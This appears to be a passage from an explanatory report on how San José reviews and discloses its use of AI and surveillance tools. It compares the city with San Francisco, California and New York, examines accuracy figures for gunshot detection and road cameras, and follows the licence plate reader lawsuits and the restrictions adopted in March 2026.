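Residents can comment on a project at any time through an online form, by email or by post. For gunshot detection, the city also promises to investigate complaints and decide on corrective action if necessary. Neither protocol commits the city to publishing comments or its replies, so residents may have no way of knowing that others raised the same problem.

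The police have published rules for City of San José licence plate readers as well, including a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities.

### What a legal duty adds

San Francisco had to build its inventory by asking departments which AI products they were already using. The city's technology department did not generally know, as the Board of Supervisors acknowledged in an ordinance, Chapter 22J. The ordinance requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions. Gazetteer SF reported that the answers must cover the data a system collects and its potential risks.

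This method can find old software that San José could miss because no new purchase brings it to the city's attention. Government Technology reported that the bill also gave the chief information officer six months to publish a first inventory and a year to write impact assessments. Like San José, San Francisco allows omissions. Its departments do not have to declare AI that they use solely for internal administration or cybersecurity.

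The deadlines have not produced a complete list on time. The City and County of San Francisco called the first release of its *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* preliminary and promised a full inventory by January 2026. The city still called the dataset preliminary when it updated the description on 1 February 2026. In March, the city's *Responsible Use of AI in City Government* also linked to a "preliminary list".

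San Diego County's elected supervisors adopted an AI policy, while San Francisco's elected board passed an ordinance. San Diego County's *Artificial intelligence* summarizes the policy and lists the county's current AI systems on one page.

A legal duty to disclose automated systems can fail, as it did in California's state government. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list high-risk automated systems that help make important decisions about people. In 2025, the department reported none. Yet the prison system had used COMPAS, software that predicts whether a person will reoffend, for at least a decade, and the employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. The next report, in June 2026, listed six systems. KPBS reported that the technology department found more because it checked agencies' answers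 more thoroughly and met with them about their systems.

A commentary in CalMatters (2026) goes too far in taking the episode as evidence that transparency rules fail even to tell the public what the government is doing. The law forced the state to put an implausible answer in writing, which journalists could compare with known systems, and to answer again a year later. San José's administrative policy gives outsiders less to enforce if an entry is late or missing. But the state's second report improved because officials questioned the agencies, and San José can do that without an ordinance. Under the Handbook, every department already has an AI lead who deals with the Digital Privacy Office. Once a year, the office could send each lead the department's entries and ask what is missing.

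## Has the review changed how the city uses AI?

San José has refused technology on privacy grounds at least four times. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice*, an undated web page of past decisions, lists the refusals:

- a pilot of ten smart light poles with cameras and sensors, because the system did not handle its video securely;
- bands to track schoolchildren's location and health, for which the vendor offered to pay the city $10,000;
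- cameras to identify and track people experiencing chronic homelessness;
- a licence plate reader vendor's shared database, which would have opened the city's records to other police agencies without its approval.

All four refusals were privacy decisions made before the AI Policy. They already appear in an earlier version of the list, which the City of San José wrote shortly before its council voted on plate readers in September 2022. The later page adds no refusals, though the city describes the list as incomplete. The list therefore shows that the privacy officer could stop a project, but not that the AI Review has stopped one. Three of the four refusals were of vendors' offers, which are probably easier to turn down than a city department's plan.

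The office more often approves a project with conditions. It let the Department of Transportation use AI cameras at intersections if they recorded no audio and kept only short clips of incidents such as near misses. The page does not describe the department's original plan, so a reader can't tell whether these conditions changed the project or the department already intended to meet them.

### The city's own scores

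In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Before it had an AI policy, the City of San José graded itself from one to four on each of the framework's 72 items. One meant no action yet, two meant early progress, three meant fully established, and four meant established and constantly improving.

| Category | What it covers | Average score |
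|---|---|---|
| Govern | Building a culture of risk management | 2.3 |
| Manage | Acting on risks in order of importance | 2.3 |
| Map | Understanding a system's context and its risks | 2.8 |
| Measure | Assessing and tracking those risks | 1.7 |

The city scored highest on identifying possible problems, which is the purpose of its forms, and lowest on measuring whether they occurred. The city said the low score was partly because many Measure items concern how developers build a model, while San José buys most of its systems. But the assessment also found no adequate procedures for stress tests, recording errors or detecting drift (a change in performance over time), all of which a buyer can do without seeing the vendor's code.

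The averages are rough because city staff rated their own work. Staff also found some items so repetitive that they gave them virtually the same rating, so one weakness could count several times.

The AI Policy of June 2024 closed the largest formal gap by setting citywide principles and assigning roles. Its 24-hour deadline for reporting harm gives staff a way to raise problems, and its rule on halting unhelpful systems partly covers decommissioning. Better testing requires more than a policy. The city planned to "explore" working with a third party on better evaluation, and the test results it has published since then cover individual systems.

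Gunshot detection is the best documented of these. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit of San Francisco by its Controller's Office, uses San José as a comparison and reproduces a table of the San José system's results for 2023. From late February to early July, 42 of 129 alerts (33%) were false. In the rest of the year, 9 of 141 (6%) were false. The table gives no reason for the improvement, but a council member could use it to decide whether the system was worth keeping.

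The gunshot detection data still has gaps. Staff could not classify 37 of the year's 270 alerts, and the column for missed gunshots contains only "N/A", although the Data Usage Protocol requires the police to count them.

### What an accuracy figure needs

In September 2025 the city released results for the vehicle-mounted cameras it uses to look for problems in the street. *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (City of San José, 2025) reports 97% accuracy for potholes and 88% for trash or debris, but doesn't define accuracy. The pothole figure could be the share of potholes the software found, the share of its alerts that were correct, or the share of all images it classified correctly.

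The difference is large when the software is looking for something rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images show a pothole. Software that never reported one would classify 99% of the images correctly. If it instead found 97 of the potholes but wrongly flagged 3% of the other 9,900 images, it would raise 297 false alarms, and about three out of four alerts would send a crew to an undamaged road.

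To judge the 97% figure, a reader would need the number of images, the share that contained potholes, and separate counts of missed potholes and false alarms. The city would also have to confirm that it tested the software on images not used for training, including some taken in rain or poor light. Even then, the result would mean little without a comparison with the current method, in which residents report potholes to the city.

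The acceptable error rate also depends on what the software detects. The city also trained it to spot parking violations and lived-in vehicles, but the release gives no accuracy figure for either. A false pothole alert wastes a crew's time, while a mistaken report that someone is living in a van could bring officials to a person's door.

The city may also have been inconsistent in letting the pilot detect lived-in vehicles after refusing cameras that track homeless people. The pilot is less invasive, because its protocol forbids using the data to identify anyone. But the location of a lived-in vehicle is still information about whoever sleeps in it, and residents could reasonably expect the review to explain why the city allowed one use and refused the other.

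The Information Technology Department, which includes the Digital Privacy Office, led the pilot, and the department's head, Khaled Tawfik, praised it in the news release. An officer who found that the software worked badly would have to report it inside the department that was promoting it, though this does not show that the office was lenient.

### Police licence plate readers

Licence plate readers are the hardest test of the review because they record almost everyone who drives in San José and the police consider them indispensable. A camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. The system immediately checks each plate against "hot lists" of wanted vehicles, and police can search the stored records later to see where a car has been.

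The police have used licence plate readers on patrol cars since 2006 and fixed cameras since 2022, according to *Verified Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2025), which the civil liberties organisations EFF and ACLU of Northern California filed in a lawsuit against the city. The network grew from 149 cameras at the end of 2023 to at least 474 by November 2025.

The city's rules for automated license plate readers came out of a privacy review, before the city had an AI Review. The 22 August 2022 version of San José's *Data Usage Protocol (DUP) for Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Technology* let police use the data to investigate any felony or misdemeanour, find at-risk missing people and help other agencies in California. It prohibited use in immigration matters, monitoring of legally protected activities such as protests, and automated fines that no employee had checked.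 Police could keep the records for one year. They had to log the purpose of every search, but they did not need a warrant.

Even without the review, San José would have needed some written rules for its plate readers. A state law in force since 2016 requires police agencies that use them to have a usage and privacy policy, according to the San José Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader Policy*. The review had a clearer effect on data sharing. The city refused to join the vendor's shared database, so other Californian agencies needed individual agreements with San José.

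Despite those agreements, agencies searched the database almost four million times between June 2024 and June 2025, according to the complaint. San José police made 261,711 of those searches, so outside agencies made about 93%. A single query might cover many cities' databases, so most of the outside searches may not have been aimed at San José drivers, but they still went through San José's records.

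The complaint also argues that nearly everyone in the database was under no suspicion. In 2024 the cameras made about 361 million scans, and roughly one in 390 matched a hot list. The complaint gives a much higher match rate for October 2025, 6.4%, probably because it divides matches by vehicles instead of scans. One wanted car can produce many matches, so neither figure is the share of drivers the police were looking for. Still, by either figure, most of the records are of people who were not on a hot list.

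### The arguments over the cameras

Public opinion of San José's Flock Safety cameras shifted in 2025. In *Why San José Leaders Embrace Flock While the Rest of the Bay*, Dodge (2026) recalls that many residents supported the cameras in April 2024, when Mayor Matt Mahan installed the 235th. Just over a year later, the news site 404 Media reported that federal immigration agents were using data from Flock cameras.

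In November 2025, the immigrant rights group SIREN and the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations sued the city. They want police to get a warrant before searching the stored records, and they argue that searches without one violate the privacy and search provisions of California's constitution. They did not ask the court to remove the cameras or end the hot list alerts.

The main legal question is whether the network is more like an ordinary street camera or a tracking device. The plaintiffs cite *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the US Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location. That case involved seven days of data, while San José kept a year of data. A plate reader records a car only when it passes, so its record has more gaps than a phone's. But the plaintiffs also cite research in which four approximate locations were enough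 to single out one person, and a commuter could pass four cameras in a day.

City Attorney Susana Alcala Wood told San José Spotlight that the cameras photograph only vehicles on public streets. The city asked the court to dismiss the case, and a judge sided with it in a tentative ruling, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*. The plaintiffs' lawyers still had a hearing before the ruling became final. Three residents have also filed a federal class action under the Fourth Amendment, which the Institute for Justice announced in *Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit* (2026).

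The police argue that the cameras make up for a shortage of officers. In a *Mercury News* interview republished in GovTech's *San Jose PD Defends License Plate Cameras While Scaling Back Data Access*, the chief, Paul Joseph, credited them with quick arrests after a shooting at a shopping mall, the abduction of a teenage girl and the killing of a 17-year-old boy. A fast arrest in such serious cases may prevent another crime, but the examples don't show how many cases police would have solved without the cameras, or how often they needed records more than a month old.

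The two sides also disagree about whether data has reached federal agencies. A security analyst claimed that other California police forces had searched San José's records on behalf of federal authorities as recently as June 2025. The city acknowledges that abbreviations such as "ICE" appeared in outside agencies' searches but says it found no evidence that immigration officials received the data. The logs alone cannot settle this because they record the reason an officer entered for a search but not what the officer did with the results.

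### The restrictions of March 2026

The city council unanimously tightened the rules on 10 March 2026, after about 100 people had spoken, as Phan (2026), in *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*, reported. According to Local News Matters (2026), the council:

- cut the default retention period from one year to 30 days;
- banned cameras outside abortion clinics, providers of gender-affirming care, consulates and places of worship;
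- required outside agencies to give a case number and the type of crime;
- required a senior officer to approve requests from agencies without a sharing agreement;
- told the City Manager's Office to look into other vendors.

Mahan said the city had "struck the right balance". The critics still wanted warrants. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the organisations behind the lawsuit, told The Mercury News that a month of records would still reveal people's travel patterns and associations. Thirty days is also longer than the seven days at issue in *Carpenter*. But the change shortens the period police can routinely search by about 92%.

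The shorter period does much less to prevent misuse of recent data, which is what someone needs to find a person now. In September 2026 ABC7's *San Jose police officer fired for allegedly sharing Flock camera data* (2026) reported that an officer had used his personal phone to search the system for his cousin, a suspect in a domestic violence case. He located the victim's car and passed on the location, according to the police chief in KQED's *It’s Not Illegal for California Police to Misuse Flock Data*.

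The case also shows a limit of the audit logs. When the council adopted the original rules, privacy officer Albert Gehami told San José Spotlight (2022) that the city could use the logs to check how police were using the technology. In March 2026 police officials said audits had found no improper access. Those audits either missed the officer's searches or took place before them, and either way he got the location before anyone stopped him. Mahan and Vice Mayor Pam Foley responded by proposing tighter access rules and asked the state to consider criminal penalties for misuse. City officials also called for more audits.

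### Did the review bring about the change?

Outside pressure explains the March restrictions better than the review does. The city had kept the one-year retention period since 2022, even as the camera network grew substantially. It shortened the period four months after the lawsuit, while neighbouring cities were dropping Flock and local groups were urging San José to follow. The plaintiffs had objected to cameras near clinics and places of worship, and the new rules restrict cameras there. Joseph told The Mercury News that the changes were meant to address the privacy concerns that had led other cities to give up the technology.

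The Digital Privacy Office may have advised the police privately, but Joseph did not credit it in that interview. According to the San Francisco auditors, the office publicly reported for 2023 that it had checked access logs, accuracy and program summaries, and that the police had followed their protocol. This kind of check can show whether police deleted records after a year, but not whether they needed to keep them that long.

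The review helped indirectly, because the city's record-keeping rules gave its critics some of their best evidence. The protocol required police to log their searches, and the plaintiffs took their search totals from audit documents that had become public. The 2022 decision against the shared database also looks wise now that Mountain View has found that federal agencies accessed one of its cameras through a nationwide search setting. But that decision did not settle everything about federal access, since Joseph's 2026 memo lists disabling a "Federal Sharing" setting among the department's safeguards.

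### What outsiders have concluded

What Works Cities, a Bloomberg-backed programme that certifies cities for their use of data, gave San José a gold certification for 2023. Its accompanying profile, *San José, California, USA*, praises the AI Review framework and the public register as a way to reduce risk and increase trust, but does not measure either. The profile is good evidence that San José had built a process early, but weak evidence of its effects.

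Some of the city's own advisers were much more critical. Two members of San José's Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce, set up in 2018, resigned in March and May 2022, according to VICE's *The ‘Capital of Silicon Valley’ Is Ignoring Its Privacy Experts*. One wrote that officials publicly claimed the taskforce's "support" when the city had only asked it questions. The other, Roxana Marachi, a privacy researcher at San José State University, said members learned about the Flock purchase only after the city had signed the contract.

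The original privacy assessment for the plate readers had called public reaction "overwhelmingly positive", with 80% of respondents very comfortable. After Marachi asked how many people had answered, the city added that eight of the eleven respondents were very comfortable. The city replied that the taskforce was never an approval body, that the city had notified more than 100 community organisations, and that it would do more outreach. The city's record of the council's vote that September also mentioned contact with over 200 families. The resignations predate the AI Review, so they are evidence about how the city tends to consult people, not about the current procedure.

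The San Francisco auditors admired San José's approach. San Francisco uses the same approval process for an anonymous people counter in a park as for a drone capable of facial recognition. Thirty-one older technologies there still had no approved policy, 22 of them belonging to the police, and the sheriff and district attorney had exempted another 48. The auditors recommended that San Francisco match oversight to risk, as San José does. The city's Board of Supervisors disagreed, saying its technology committee already did this in practice.

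This praise is mainly for the design of San José's review. The auditors relied on the city's manual, its annual reports and interviews with its staff, and did not test whether its departments followed the rules.

New York's state comptroller audited New York City's oversight of AI in 2023 and found in a 2026 follow-up that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city still had no complete inventory or formal process for public concerns, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. San José's rules are stronger on paper, since its review is compulsory and residents can send comments to the privacy office. But it took an outsider to find New York's weaknesses, by comparing what the city had promised with what it did.

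The San José City Auditor could do the same, but none of the seven reports the auditor lists from December 2025 to August 2026 is about the AI Review. They cover subjects such as sewer rates, housing loans and police staffing. An audit could start with a sample of the systems that the Digital Privacy Office rated low risk, because those skip the full review.
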